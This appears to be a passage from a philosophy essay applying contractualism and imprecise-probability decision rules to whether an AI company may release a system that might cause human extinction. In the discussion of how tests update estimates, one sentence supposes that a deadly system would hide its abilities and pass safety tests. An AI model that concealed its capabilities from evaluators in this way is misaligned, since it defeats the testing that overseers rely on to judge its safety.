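credence in the event = Σ *x* × (credence that the chance is *x*)

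For the finished system, the principle implies that the company's credence in extinction should be 10% if its credence in the deadly case is 10%. That is true but unhelpful. The principle lets someone who already knows the chance correct a mistaken credence, but anyone else has to start with credences about what the chance is.

A defender of the objective view might look for a better description of the people at risk, as Steuwer does in Dust, but no description picks out a person whom the company knows will die. In Dust, the government knows that someone will die but not who. Here, either everyone will die or no one will, and the company doesn't know which.

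One could also say that the system's behaviour is still a matter of chance at the level of agents, because the company can choose to release the system but can't choose for it to be safe, much as a person can flip a coin but can't choose the exact force. However, the parameters already exist when the company decides, so the system is more like a coin that has landed and been covered than one that nobody has flipped. It also resembles the Californian's genetic predisposition, a fact about molecules that Steuwer counts as settled even though nobody in Dust has observed it. It would be odd, then, to count the parameters as open because nobody has read them. Even if the system's behaviour did have some chance between 0 and 1, the company would still need credences about how large that chance was.

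The defender could instead appeal to the chances before training, when the outcome may have been open. But the company has to justify releasing the system as well as training it. Steuwer accepts Frick's test that each action must be justifiable to everyone when the agent performs it. He uses it to explain why commanders who pick pilots by a fair draw can't cite the draw to defend sending the doomed pilots on the mission. By the same test, an earlier chance that training would go well doesn't make it permissible to release a system that is already deadly.

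The earlier chance can also determine what credence someone should have. Someone who tosses a fair coin and covers it without looking should have a credence of one half in heads, because she knows what the chance was before the toss and has learned nothing since. If the company knew that its training method had a 10% chance of producing a deadly system, and had no further evidence about the one it made, then 10% would be the right credence for anyone in its position. Objective chance would then settle the dispute with the critic. But nobody has the record of similar training runs needed to measure such a chance, and any later test of the system would be further evidence, which could change the right credence.

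The finished system also makes it harder for Steuwer to answer Frick. Steuwer argues that justifiability is already an idealised notion, so it should not depend on the decision-maker's ignorance of who the victim is. If so, it isn't obvious why it should depend on her ignorance of what her system will do. If it depended on neither, only the facts would matter, a standard Steuwer rejects. He could set aside only ignorance of identity, since correcting that still leaves the decision-maker with something she can use. But then credence would determine a person's prospects under the finished system.

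His argument from fairness doesn't apply here either. Lotteries are fair or unfair because some people win and others lose, but in an extinction nobody loses so that somebody else can win. If the system is deadly, everyone is doomed. But a 10% credence in an already settled extinction and a known 10% chance of one are both worth 5 years to the person in the running example, and it is hard to see why she should find the first worse.

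### Risks that depend on future events

Whether a real AI system causes a catastrophe may depend partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether someone steals it or its operators act on a warning. Steuwer says that nothing at the level of agents settles the next presidential election in advance, and the same is presumably true of thefts and of how operators respond to warnings. If so, these risks are still objective chances after the company has finished the system.

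The company still has to estimate those chances, but it may not need to be very precise. Suppose it thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. Its credence in extinction is then 10%, as it was for the finished system. Release is worth 9 years to the person in the running example if the chance is 2% and 1 year if it is 18%. She gains either way, so the company doesn't have to say how probable each possibility is. With the finished system, the two possibilities were a gain of 10 years and a loss of 40, so the verdict depended on how probable the company thought each one was.

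The two kinds of risk also call for different precautions. Testing before release could reveal whether the finished system was deadly, but not how a truly random event would turn out.

Most actual risks probably combine the two. Suppose the company has a 5% credence that its system is already deadly, and that if it isn't, there is a 5% chance that someone will steal it and use it to cause extinction. The total probability of extinction is 9.75%, so release is worth about 5.1 years to her. If the company inspected the system perfectly and released it only after a good result, the value would rise to about 7.1 years, because the first risk would be gone. Reducing the second risk would take better security, however well the company understood its system.

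## Imprecise probabilities and rules for deciding with them

Nobody can measure the chance that a newly trained AI system is deadly, and the evidence may not single out a credence to use instead. Many philosophers and economists think someone in this position should have an imprecise probability, which is a set of probability functions rather than a single one. The company would then calculate a range of expected changes for each person, and it would need a rule for choosing when the range includes both gains and losses.

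### Betting on an urn

Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet that the next marble will be red than that it will be blue. They would also rather bet that it won't be red than that it won't be blue.

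No single probability function justifies both choices for someone who maximises her expected winnings. The first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than blue. A bet against red wins on blue or yellow and a bet against blue wins on red or yellow, so the second choice makes sense only if blue is more probable than red. Both preferred bets have known chances of winning, 1 in 3 for red and 2 in 3 for not red. The other two bets are ambiguous because the evidence doesn't settle their probabilities. Experimenters have often found this pattern of choices, though some results suggest it is rarer than people used to think.

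An imprecise probability for the urn is a set of probability functions, one for each possible mix of marbles. The probability of red is 1/3 in every function, while the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. Each member normally updates on new evidence in the usual way.

### Fragile numbers and averages

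A precise probability can also partly reflect thin evidence, because new evidence may easily change it. For example, someone who begins by treating every possible bias as equally likely gives a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and to a coin that nobody has tossed. If each coin then landed heads once, her estimate would rise to about 67% for the untossed coin but only to 50.5% for the other. Before those tosses, however, a ticket that pays $10 on heads is worth $5 to her with either coin. The fact that her estimate for the untossed coin would change more easily therefore gives her no reason to prefer the coin she knows more about.

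Averaging the set discards the same information. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, considers an urn with 30 red marbles and 70 that are yellow or blue. Someone who treats every mix as equally likely puts yellow at 35%, and so should prefer a bet on yellow to a bet on red. Bradley objects that she has no grounds for that assumption. In the AI example, the midpoint between 0.1% and 90% is about 45%. At that probability, building leaves the person 12.5 years worse off. The calculation would be the same if everyone had excellent evidence that the risk was 45%.

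### Choosing with a range

Suppose the company's set contains every probability of extinction from 0.1% to 90%. Building is then worth anything from +9.95 to −35 years to the person in the running example, while not building is worth 0 at every probability in the set. Chandler defines the first five rules below, among others, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. The sixth is a compromise between the fourth and the fifth.

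| Rule | An option is permissible if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | no single alternative is better at every probability in the set | May build or not build |
| E-admissibility | it is best, or equal best, at some probability in the set | May build or not build |
| Interval dominance | its best expectation is at least as high as every alternative's worst | May build or not build |
| Maximin | no alternative has a higher worst expectation | Must not build |
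| Maximax | no alternative has a higher best expectation | Must build |
| Weighted mix | no alternative has a higher mix of worst and best expectations | Depends on the weights |

If *w* is the weight on the worst expectation, the mix for building is

9.95(1 − w) − 35w = 9.95 − 44.95w

which is negative when *w* is above about 0.22. To justify building, the company would have to give the best expectation at least three and a half times as much weight as the worst. Hill (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, develops rules of this kind because experiments suggest that not everyone tries to avoid ambiguity.

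The three permissive rules can disagree when the company has more options. If the set runs from 1% to 90%, building with the earlier precaution, which halves the probability of extinction but takes a tenth of a year from her, is worth between −12.6 and +9.65 years to her. Building without it is worth between −35 and +9.5. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance lets the company leave the precaution out. Maximality doesn't, because building with the precaution is better for her at every probability in the set.

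Maximality and E-admissibility give different verdicts on a weaker system that would bring her only 3 good years, at half the probability of extinction. Compared with this system, the full system is better for her if p is below about 25%, and building nothing is better if p is above about 14%. E-admissibility rules the weaker system out because it is never the best choice. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is better at every probability in the set. It is hard to see how the company could defend choosing a system that is worse for her than some alternative whatever the right probability is.

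Maximin need not forbid AI forever. Suppose the safety work from the first section, which takes one of the person's 10 good years, would cut any probability of extinction to a fifth of its original value. Building later is then worth between +0.18 and +8.99 years to her across the original range of probabilities, so maximin requires the company to build later. Maximality rules out never building but still permits building now, which is better for her than building later if p is below about 2.5%.

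### Why thin evidence may call for a range

Elga (2010) opposes imprecise probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of their appeal. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You have to say how probable it is that the next object will be toothpaste. Nothing seems to favour 54% over 18%, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because the problem is the evidence rather than the calculation. Defenders of imprecision such as James Joyce and Isaac Levi think a precise number would be unwarranted in cases like this.

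If one instead treats all the possibilities as equally likely, the result depends on how one describes them. Chandler points out that someone who knows nothing about a quantity also knows nothing about its reciprocal, yet spreading probability evenly over one spreads it unevenly over the other. A similar problem affects estimates of AI catastrophe. If someone treats every value of p as equally likely, her overall probability is 50%, and building is worth −15 years. If, with no more information, she uses a chain of six stages with the same unknown probability at each, and treats every value of that probability as equally likely, her overall probability is the average of its sixth power. That average is 1/7, or about 14%, so building is worth about +2.9 years.

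A range can also arise when every number in an estimate is precise. Suppose that extinction follows only if two safeguards both fail, and that each has a 40% chance of failing, but nobody knows how the failures are related. The chance that both fail could then be anything from 0 to 40%, so building is worth between +10 and −10 years. Choosing 16% would mean assuming, without evidence, that the failures are independent.

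Disagreement between experts is another reason to use a set of probability functions. Suppose one expert puts the chance of failure at 1/3 for each of two safeguards, another puts it at 2/3, and both think the failures are independent. They then put the chance of both safeguards failing at 1/9 and 4/9, which average about 28%. But the average chance of each safeguard failing is 1/2, so if the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 25%. Averaging therefore makes the failures look related, though both experts think they are not. A set containing both experts' functions preserves their agreement that the failures are independent.

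### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that no rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities is acceptable. He imagines someone who cares only about money and knows that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is irrational.

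Bet A is worth taking on its own if the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, so anyone with a precise probability accepts at least one of them. But if a person's probability is a range from 10% to 80%, a permissive rule lets her refuse A and then refuse B. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting an AI system as too risky and then rejecting a programme of defences as too speculative, although adopting both would leave everyone better off whatever happened.

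Elga thinks the available repairs fail. One is to choose as if the probability of rain were 45%, the midpoint of her range, but then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to her. If the evidence is too thin to support a probability of 45%, it seems too thin to support that price. Another is to say that her range narrows when she refuses Bet A, making her confident enough of rain to accept Bet B, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather.

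Mahtani's *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016) shows that maximin avoids the problem. The argument works backwards from the second bet. If the agent has accepted A, accepting B guarantees her $5, while refusing B leaves her with a lowest expected payoff of −$5. If she has refused A, accepting B has a lowest expected payoff of −$7.50, so she will refuse B and get nothing. If she expects to keep following the rule, she is therefore choosing between a guaranteed $5 and nothing when she decides about A, so she accepts both bets.

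Elga (2012) concedes this point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Chandler proves that a person who follows maximin will always accept at least one of the two bets if she correctly anticipates her later beliefs and choices. He also proves that maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance can still let her refuse both.

Elga adds that maximin sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, which would be a serious fault in a company that ought to be testing its systems. Suppose the company's probability of extinction is exactly 15%, so that building is worth +2.5 years. A test has two equally likely results. One would lower the probability to 5% and the other would raise it to 25%, but experts disagree about which result would do which, and the company's set includes both views. After either result, its range would include 25%, the worst expectation would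 be −2.5 years and maximin would forbid building. The company would therefore prefer to build without the test, even if the test were free.

Bradley and Steele (2014), also defending imprecision, argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong. They think a reasonable rule may permit someone to refuse both bets, provided it doesn't require her to. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's objection fails if imprecise credences are a case of vagueness, like that of "tall". Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, argue that moving from an imprecise state to a precise one without new evidence can be rational, though the reverse never is. That makes narrowing a range less strange than Elga suggests. But a person at risk would get little reassurance from this if a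 developer with a range from 1% to 40% arbitrarily settled on 1%.

Philosophers still disagree about decision rules for imprecise probabilities. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise probabilities bet unstably, which undermines replies that assume they can predict their own later choices. Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, criticises rules that Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud proposed in response to such problems, because the rules are hard to reconcile with some choices like Ellsberg's.

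Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't settle which probability the company should use. He says the same evidence may permit more than one probability, as long as each is precise.

### Whether avoiding ambiguity helps

*Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the main practical argument for imprecise probabilities, that avoiding ambiguity is sometimes desirable. If avoiding ambiguity is never desirable, people who mainly want to make good decisions may have no reason to use a set of probabilities.

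One reason for doubt is that someone betting on the urn can toss a fair coin and bet on blue if it lands heads or yellow if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is then exactly 1 in 3, whatever the mix of marbles, so she has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red. This method doesn't work for AI, because if a company tosses a coin to decide whether to build, its set of probabilities for what happens if it does build stays as wide as before.

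Suspicion may also explain Ellsberg's choices. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people avoid the ambiguous bets because, in ordinary life, someone who offers a bet usually knows something they don't. That gives them a reason to be cautious even if their probabilities are precise. An AI company also knows more about its system than the people it puts at risk, so some of their reluctance to accept the risk may come from distrust of the company.

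Critics have also argued that imprecise probabilities expose people to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Bradley (2012) answers that this argument assumes anyone who won't bet on an event will bet against it at the same odds. Someone with little evidence may reasonably refuse both bets. By the same reasoning, a person can refuse to rely on a system being safe without being committed to the view that it is dangerous.

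But avoiding a sure loss doesn't guarantee good results. *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) compared computer players that bet on simulated coins. Each player began with no information about the coin's bias. In each of a test's 1,000 games, it saw four new tosses and then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. None of the players with imprecise probabilities did better overall than "Stan", a player with precise probabilities that began by treating every bias as equally likely. Each of them also did worse than Stan for at least one bias.

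In one of their examples, a coin with a 90% chance of heads has landed heads 8 times out of 9. Stan puts the probability of heads at about 82% and bets on heads. The imprecise player's range still runs from 8% to 98%. It weights the best expectation by three quarters and the worst by one quarter, and at the odds on offer it bets on tails. With the same weights, the rule would forbid building in the running example, where the weighted average is about −1.3 years.

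Peden and colleagues describe a dilemma about how wide a set of probabilities should be. A wide set represents ignorance well but responds slowly to evidence, while a narrow one responds faster but depends on assumptions that nobody knows to be true. Their result is a strong objection to wide sets when evidence arrives quickly and mistakes are survivable. It is a weaker one for AI catastrophe, because people can't refine their estimates through repeated trials when a single failure could cause extinction.

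### Which estimates belong in the set

Someone has to choose the set of probabilities for AI catastrophe, whereas in Ellsberg's urn the description of the marbles determines it. That choice can matter more than the decision rule. The table treats some published estimates as probabilities of extinction if the company builds, although they measure different things.

| Estimates in the set | Range | Expected change, in years | Weight on the worst above which a mix forbids building |
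|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two groups' medians in the forecasting tournament | 0.38% to 3% | +9.8 to +8.5 | None |
| Middle half of the answers to AI Impacts | 1% to 25% | +9.5 to −2.5 | 0.79 |
| The range used above | 0.1% to 90% | +9.95 to −35 | 0.22 |
| From LeCun to Yampolskiy | 0% to 99% | +10 to −39.5 | 0.20 |

If the company includes every published estimate in its set, one person can determine the worst case. Suppose a thousand researchers put p at 5% or less and one puts it at 90%. Without the 90% estimate, building is worth at least 7.5 years and every rule in the earlier table requires it. Adding that estimate would hardly change the median, but it makes maximin forbid building, because the set doesn't record how many people hold each view.

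A lone optimist has a similar power under maximality. If everyone else puts p between 1% and 90%, the company must take the precaution that halves the risk. But if one person puts p at 0.1%, the company may omit it, because at that probability the precaution's burden on the person in the running example slightly outweighs its benefit to her. A company could therefore gain more freedom by finding one expert with a low enough estimate.

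Extreme estimates can also prevent the set from responding to evidence. Ordinary updating never changes a probability of 0 or 1, so if the set includes both for extinction, its range stays at 0 to 1 after any number of tests. Less extreme estimates can change. Suppose that a system passes two independent tests, and that passing each is ten times as likely for a safe system as for a deadly one. The 90% estimate would drop to about 8%, and maximin would then require building. A 99% estimate would need a third pass. But this assumes that everyone agrees about what the tests show. If someone who starts at 90% thinks that a deadly system would hide its abilities and pass just as easily, her estimate would stay at 90% however often it passed.

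One proposed remedy, Alpha Cut, removes poor predictors by dropping any probability function that gave the evidence less than a fixed fraction of the highest probability given by any function in the set. Peden and colleagues set that fraction at 75% and found that players using Alpha Cut did no better than ordinary imprecise players. Alpha Cut can also produce inconsistent ranges, in which the highest probability for heads and the lowest for tails don't add up to 1.

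For AI, the rule might remove people for mistakes that have little to do with catastrophic risk. In the forecasting tournament, the superforecasters thought AI's success at the Mathematical Olympiad only 27% as probable as the experts did, so a 75% cut would remove the superforecasters along with their low estimate of extinction. But short-run accuracy in that tournament was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. If the rule had been applied to a question on green hydrogen, which the experts forecast less accurately, it might have removed the experts instead.

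The company could instead include only the probabilities that the evidence permits. This is the most natural proposal, since thin evidence was the reason for using a set, but it brings back the dispute about what the evidence supports. Anyone who wants to exclude Yampolskiy's 99% or LeCun's zero has to say what rules it out. Calling an estimate extreme isn't enough, because an unusual estimate can still fit the evidence.

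Under maximin, the dispute would at least be narrower, because the company doesn't need to find the right value of p to justify building to the person in the running example. It only needs to show that the evidence rules out everything above 20%. But the evidence is unlikely to give the set of probabilities a sharp boundary. If it is vague whether 21% belongs in the set, then under this rule it is also vague whether the company may build.

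## What can be justified to each person when prospects are imprecise

A company can use maximin or one of its rivals to judge which option is better for one person. A contractualist also has to compare that person's complaint with other people's, and a set of probability functions gives each complaint a range of strengths instead of a single strength.

Suppose a company can build an AI system now or delay it until safety work has removed the risk of catastrophe, which here means human extinction. Alma is healthy and has nothing to gain from the system, but she would lose 40 years of life in a catastrophe. Bruno has a disease that will kill him within months, so he would lose almost nothing in one. If the company builds now, he has some chance of a cure that would give him 20 more years. If it delays, the cure will come too late for him. If p is the probability of catastrophe and q is the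 probability that Bruno is cured and lives those 20 years, Alma's complaint against building is 40p years and Bruno's complaint against delay is 20q years.

### Comparing complaints one function at a time

Suppose first that the company's set contains two functions, one on which p and q are both 2% and one on which they are both 10%. The two might rise together because a system powerful enough to find cures is also powerful enough to be dangerous.

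| Probability function | Alma's complaint against building | Bruno's complaint against delay |
|---|---|---|
| p = 2%, q = 2% | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |
| p = 10%, q = 10% | 4 years | 2 years |

Alma's complaint ranges from 0.8 to 4 years and Bruno's from 0.4 to 2. Although the ranges overlap, Alma's complaint is twice as strong as Bruno's on each function, so the company can justify delay to Bruno without knowing which function is right. Comparing her 0.8 with his 2 would mean combining a p of 2% with a q of 10%, but neither function assigns both values, so the company would be repeating the mistake of telling Ana and Ben different things about the same project.

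The company therefore needs to know which values of p go with which values of q. If an expert had also defended a p of 2% together with a q of 10%, Bruno would have the stronger complaint on that function, even though the ranges of p and q would be the same.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) compares options for individuals in a similar way. One option is better for a person than another if its expected value for her is at least as high on every probability function in the set and higher on at least one. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate which option is better for her.

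### When the order reverses

Now suppose that p is 0.1% on one function and 90% on the other, while q is 5% on both. Bruno's complaint is 1 year on both functions. Alma's is 0.04 years, or about two weeks, on the first and 36 years on the second, so neither complaint is stronger on both functions.

With a single probability function, the option that leaves the weakest complaint always passes the contractualist test. Here, building passes under the first function and delay passes under the second. A contractualist could respond in at least four ways.

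| Response | Building now | Delaying |
|---|---|---|
| Permit an option that passes on at least one function | Permitted | Permitted |
| Require an option to pass on every function | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Favour the person facing harm when the functions disagree | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Give each person her own worst case | Forbidden | Permitted |

The permissive response leaves the decision to the company, which has its own reasons to build. The company could tell Alma that, on one probability function the evidence allows, Bruno has more to lose than she does. She could answer that on another function she has 36 times as much to lose as Bruno, and the company would have no reply. The permissive response also rewards the company for not testing its system.

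Requiring an option to pass on every function forbids everything in this case, which doesn't help a company that must either build or delay. A third option can sometimes meet the requirement. Suppose the company could build a narrow medical system that cuts p to a hundredth and lowers q only from 5% to 4.9%. The strongest complaint against it is Bruno's 0.02 years on the first function and Alma's 0.36 years on the second. On each function, this is less than the strongest complaint against building the full system or against delaying. But if the narrow system lowered q to 4%, Bruno's complaint against it on the first function would be 0.2 years. It would then fail on that function, because Alma's complaint there against building the full system is only 0.04 years. So the requirement leaves a permissible option only when the compromise barely worsens Bruno's prospects.

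The third response relies on the common view that it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. The system would kill Alma, whereas Bruno's disease would kill him. The implications depend on how much weight this difference gets. If avoiding harm always came first, the company could not build even if everyone agreed that p was 0.1%, because Alma's complaint about two weeks would outweigh Bruno's about a year. If complaints about harm counted for a fixed multiple of other complaints, the multiple would have to be at least 25 for Alma's complaint to match Bruno's on the first function.

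A contractualist could use the distinction only as a tie-breaker, when the functions disagree. That favors delay here, but a small change in the highest probability can reverse the verdict. If the highest p in the set were 2.4%, Bruno's complaint would be stronger on every function and the company could build. At 2.6%, Alma's complaint would be stronger on one function by two weeks, and the company would have to delay, even if she had almost nothing to lose on all the others. The distinction is also less clear when a government imposes the delay, since it then prevents somebody else from giving Bruno a cure. And it is of little help with the person in the running example, who would receive both the harm and the benefit.

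### Each person's worst case

One version of the fourth response compares the strongest complaint each person has on any function. Alma's is 36 years and Bruno's is 1, so the company should delay. This version never reverses a ranking on which all the functions agree, because if Bruno's complaint were stronger than Alma's on every function, his strongest complaint would also be stronger than hers.

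However, it compares complaints from different functions. Suppose q were 60% on the function where p is 0.1%. Bruno's strongest complaint would then be 12 years, still less than Alma's 36. But on the function where he stands to lose 12 years, she stands to lose only two weeks.

Another version applies maximin to each person's prospect first and then compares the results, which can go badly wrong. Suppose p is 1% and q is 3% on one function, and p is 10% and q is 30% on the other. Bruno's complaint is stronger than Alma's on both functions, by 0.6 years to 0.4 on the first and by 6 to 4 on the second. Yet if the company builds, Alma loses 4 years at worst and Bruno gains only 0.6 at worst, so this version requires the company to delay. It takes the larger harm from one function and the smaller benefit from the other, although both depend on the same unknown fact about how powerful the system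 will be.

### Setting people aside

Another option is to ignore people when nobody can say what would be better for them. Kollin and colleagues develop this idea for consequentialists, who judge acts by the total good they do. Consequentialists often cannot tell how an act will affect the distant future. In the paper's main example, a donor chooses between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The malaria charity does far more for the children it reaches. But saving lives may increase the population and deplete resources, and once the donor includes future generations, the expected value of giving to the malaria charity ranges from −60 to +15, compared with +6 for the other. Both donations are then permissible. If the donor instead "brackets" future generations, leaving them out because it is indeterminate what is better for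 them, the malaria charity is the better choice.

Bracketing would be a poor way to treat people at risk from AI, whatever its merits there. For the person in the running example, building is worth 9.95 years if the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% and −35 years if it is 90%, so it is indeterminate whether building is better for her. If she and Bruno were the only people affected, bracketing would count only Bruno, who clearly gains, and would therefore imply that the company should build. She could fairly object that the company had disregarded her because it didn't know whether it was going to kill her.

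### Bradley's theorem

The trouble with maximin in Bruno's case is an instance of a more general result. Richard Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, asks how an impartial observer should judge what uncertain options offer to different people. (He is not the Bradley who answered the Dutch book argument.) He places three conditions on her judgements:

- Outcome Anonymity: it makes no difference who gets which level of well-being. If Jocelyn gets 1 and Kit gets 0, the outcome is as good as the reverse.
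- State Dominance: if one option's outcome is at least as good as another's in every possible state of the world, the first option is at least as good overall.
- Pareto for Equivalent Outcomes: if one option gives everyone at least as good a prospect as another, and gives someone a better one, it is better overall. This applies only if in every state the two outcomes are reshuffles of each other, or if both options give everyone the same in every state.

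The last condition is deliberately weak. Egalitarians reject the ordinary ex ante Pareto principle because it doesn't account for inequality in how people end up, so Bradley applies it only where the options don't differ in that inequality. He also assumes that the observer can rank all the options.

He then shows that the observer must be neutral towards ambiguity. In the example, two urns each hold ten balls that are black or white. The risky urn has five of each, and nobody knows the mix in the ambiguous one. Somebody draws a ball from each urn. Under option I, the ball from the risky urn determines who gets a benefit of 1, and under option II, the ball from the ambiguous urn does.

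| Balls drawn (risky urn, ambiguous urn) | Option I: Jocelyn, Kit | Option II: Jocelyn, Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Black, white | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| White, black | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| White, white | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, one person gets 1 and the other gets 0 under both options. By Outcome Anonymity the outcomes are equally good in each state, so by State Dominance the options are equally good overall. But if ambiguity makes a prospect worse for the person who faces it, Option I is better for both Jocelyn and Kit. By the Pareto condition it is then better overall, which contradicts the conclusion that the options are equally good.

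Bradley also proves that a prospect must be equally good for everyone, so it doesn't help to say that only Jocelyn minds ambiguity. Suppose an uncertain prospect is as good for Jocelyn as a certain 5. We could give her the prospect and Kit the 5, or the other way round. In every state, the two arrangements produce the same outcomes with Jocelyn and Kit swapped, so they are equally good overall. They are also equally good for Jocelyn. If one were better for Kit, the Pareto condition would make it better overall, so the prospect must be worth a certain 5 to Kit as well.

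The observer can't mind ambiguity on society's behalf either. She can replace each unequal outcome with an equal one that she judges just as good. Everyone then faces the same bet. This bet is no worse for any of them when the urn is ambiguous, so by the Pareto condition it is no worse overall. The same three conditions also imply that she must obey the Sure-Thing Principle, the rule in standard decision theory that a comparison between two options should ignore states in which they have the same outcome.

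### Which condition a contractualist could reject

Bradley's theorem is about which options are better overall, while contractualists compare individual complaints. But a contractualist who counts ambiguity as making people's prospects worse faces the same conflict. On her view, Jocelyn and Kit each have a complaint against option II, and nobody has one against option I. She would even have the company take a little from both of them to use the risky urn, although in every state one would still win, the other would still lose, and both would have slightly less.

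An ex ante contractualist can reply that she never accepted State Dominance. She already permits the vaccine that kills ten unidentified people, although she would forbid it if she knew who they were, whoever they turned out to be. Rejecting State Dominance in the urn case therefore raises no new objection to her view, though it won't persuade anyone who already thinks she is wrong about the vaccine. Bradley thinks rejecting State Dominance for overall judgements is the only plausible way to allow that the same prospect may be better for one person than for another. He adds that the main theories of rational choice that allow for ambiguity all depend on State Dominance. The contractualist could still accept it for one person's choices about her own life.

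An ex post contractualist would more naturally reject the Pareto condition, because she bases objections on outcomes rather than prospects. She would have no reason to choose option I just because Jocelyn and Kit both prefer it.

The third response is to deny that the observer can always rank the options. Bradley mentions it but leaves it for later work. It fits very well with comparing complaints under one probability function at a time. If the probability of a black ball from the ambiguous urn is 70%, option II raises Jocelyn's chance by 20 percentage points and lowers Kit's by the same amount. If it is 30%, the reverse is true. The two complaints are equally strong under every function in the set, so the company may choose either option, as State Dominance requires. It remains indeterminate which option is better for each of them, so the Pareto condition doesn't apply.

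This gives a contractualist a reason to compare complaints using the whole set of probabilities, without first reducing each person's range to a single cautious number. She keeps imprecise probabilities and avoids the contradiction, but in cases like Alma and Bruno's the comparison gives no answer.

Bradley also raises a problem for the view that ambiguity makes people worse off. Well-being is supposed to include everything that is good or bad for a person. If Alma lies awake because nobody knows the risk, her lost sleep already counts as a harm in every state, including those where the system turns out to be safe. Valuing her prospect less because of ambiguity would then seem to count the same harm twice.

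### Ambiguity as a burden

Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve take the opposite view in *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty* (2018). According to Jabarian's *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (2020), they hold that we should improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality both in prospects and in how people end up. They treat ambiguity as a burden that lowers the value of a prospect, so this burden can be shared unfairly.

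Their cases concern Ann and Bea, who will both go blind without treatment. A life with blindness is worth 50 to each, and a life with full sight is worth 80. One choice is between two ways of treating them:

- Ann gets a new treatment with an unknown chance of curing her, and Bea gets one with a known 50% chance.
- Both get treatments whose chance of success is somewhere between 25% and 75%.

Rowe and Voorhoeve prefer the second plan because it divides the burden equally. Suppose we give 60% of the weight to a person's worst expectation and 40% to her best. The first plan is then worth 62 to Ann and 65 to Bea, and the second is worth 63.5 to each. The total is 127 under both, so the plans differ only in how Ann and Bea share it.

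Building gives Bruno a known 5% chance of a cure, while all the ambiguity about p falls on Alma. On Rowe and Voorhoeve's view, that ambiguity adds to her complaint, but the case for delay hardly depends on this addition. If we take a weighted average of the worst and best expectations, her complaint is stronger than Bruno's as long as the worst gets more than about 2.7% of the weight, so even someone very relaxed about ambiguity would have the company delay.

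Rowe and Voorhoeve can't accept all of Bradley's conditions. In another of their comparisons, exactly one of Ann and Bea will be cured, and the chance that it will be Ann is either known to be even or completely unknown. They prefer the known chances because these give both women better prospects. This case has the same structure as Jocelyn and Kit's, so if Rowe and Voorhoeve are impartial, they have to give up State Dominance.

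They also count ambiguity a second time when it affects society as a whole. If a treatment will cure either both women or neither, with unknown chances, nobody knows how good the overall result will be, whereas the overall pattern is known in advance if the treatment will cure exactly one. Avoiding ambiguity can therefore conflict with equality, since curing both or neither is the more equal option. Jantgen (2021), in *How we ought to choose when uncertainty aversion conflicts with avoiding inequality*, argues that even people who dislike uncertainty should set that dislike aside in such a conflict. A contractualist has less need to take sides, because no individual can complain on behalf of the overall pattern.

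Jabarian objects that avoiding ambiguity can lead to the wrong treatment. He represents a treatment with two medicines as two draws from urns, where the treatment works if the balls match in colour. Two draws from an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls, replacing the first before the second, match half the time. If the urn has an unknown share *b* of black balls, they match with probability

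b² + (1 − b)²

which is 50% when *b* is one half and higher otherwise. The unknown urn is therefore at least as good whatever it contains, and a doctor who avoided it because its contents were unknown would be making a mistake. A defender of Rowe and Voorhoeve could answer that caution should apply to the patient's final prospect, which here runs from 50% to 100%, and not to each medicine separately. An AI company should likewise work out each person's range for its plan as a whole, because two parts that look alarmingly uncertain may offset each other.

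### Whose attitude to ambiguity counts

Jabarian reports that Rowe and Voorhoeve consider it rationally permissible, but not required, to dislike ambiguity. If so, Alma may dislike it while her neighbour doesn't mind, and the company has to decide whose attitude to use. The company's own attitude seems irrelevant, just as a taxi driver who enjoys not knowing the odds can't count that enjoyment as a benefit to his passengers.

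Using people's own attitudes to imprecise risk is more defensible than using their probabilities, which can be mistaken. Someone who prefers a known 10% risk to one that might be anywhere from 0 to 20% need not be making a mistake. But one AI system exposes everyone to the same risk, so the company can't follow each person's preference. If it followed the most cautious person's, she could stop nearly any project, just as the person with the highest estimate of the risk could if her own probability counted.

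Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, borrows a default rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak. When choosing for someone else, you should defer to their attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise choose the less risky option, within reason. Stefánsson argues that disliking ambiguity is a form of disliking risk, which would extend the rule to ambiguity.

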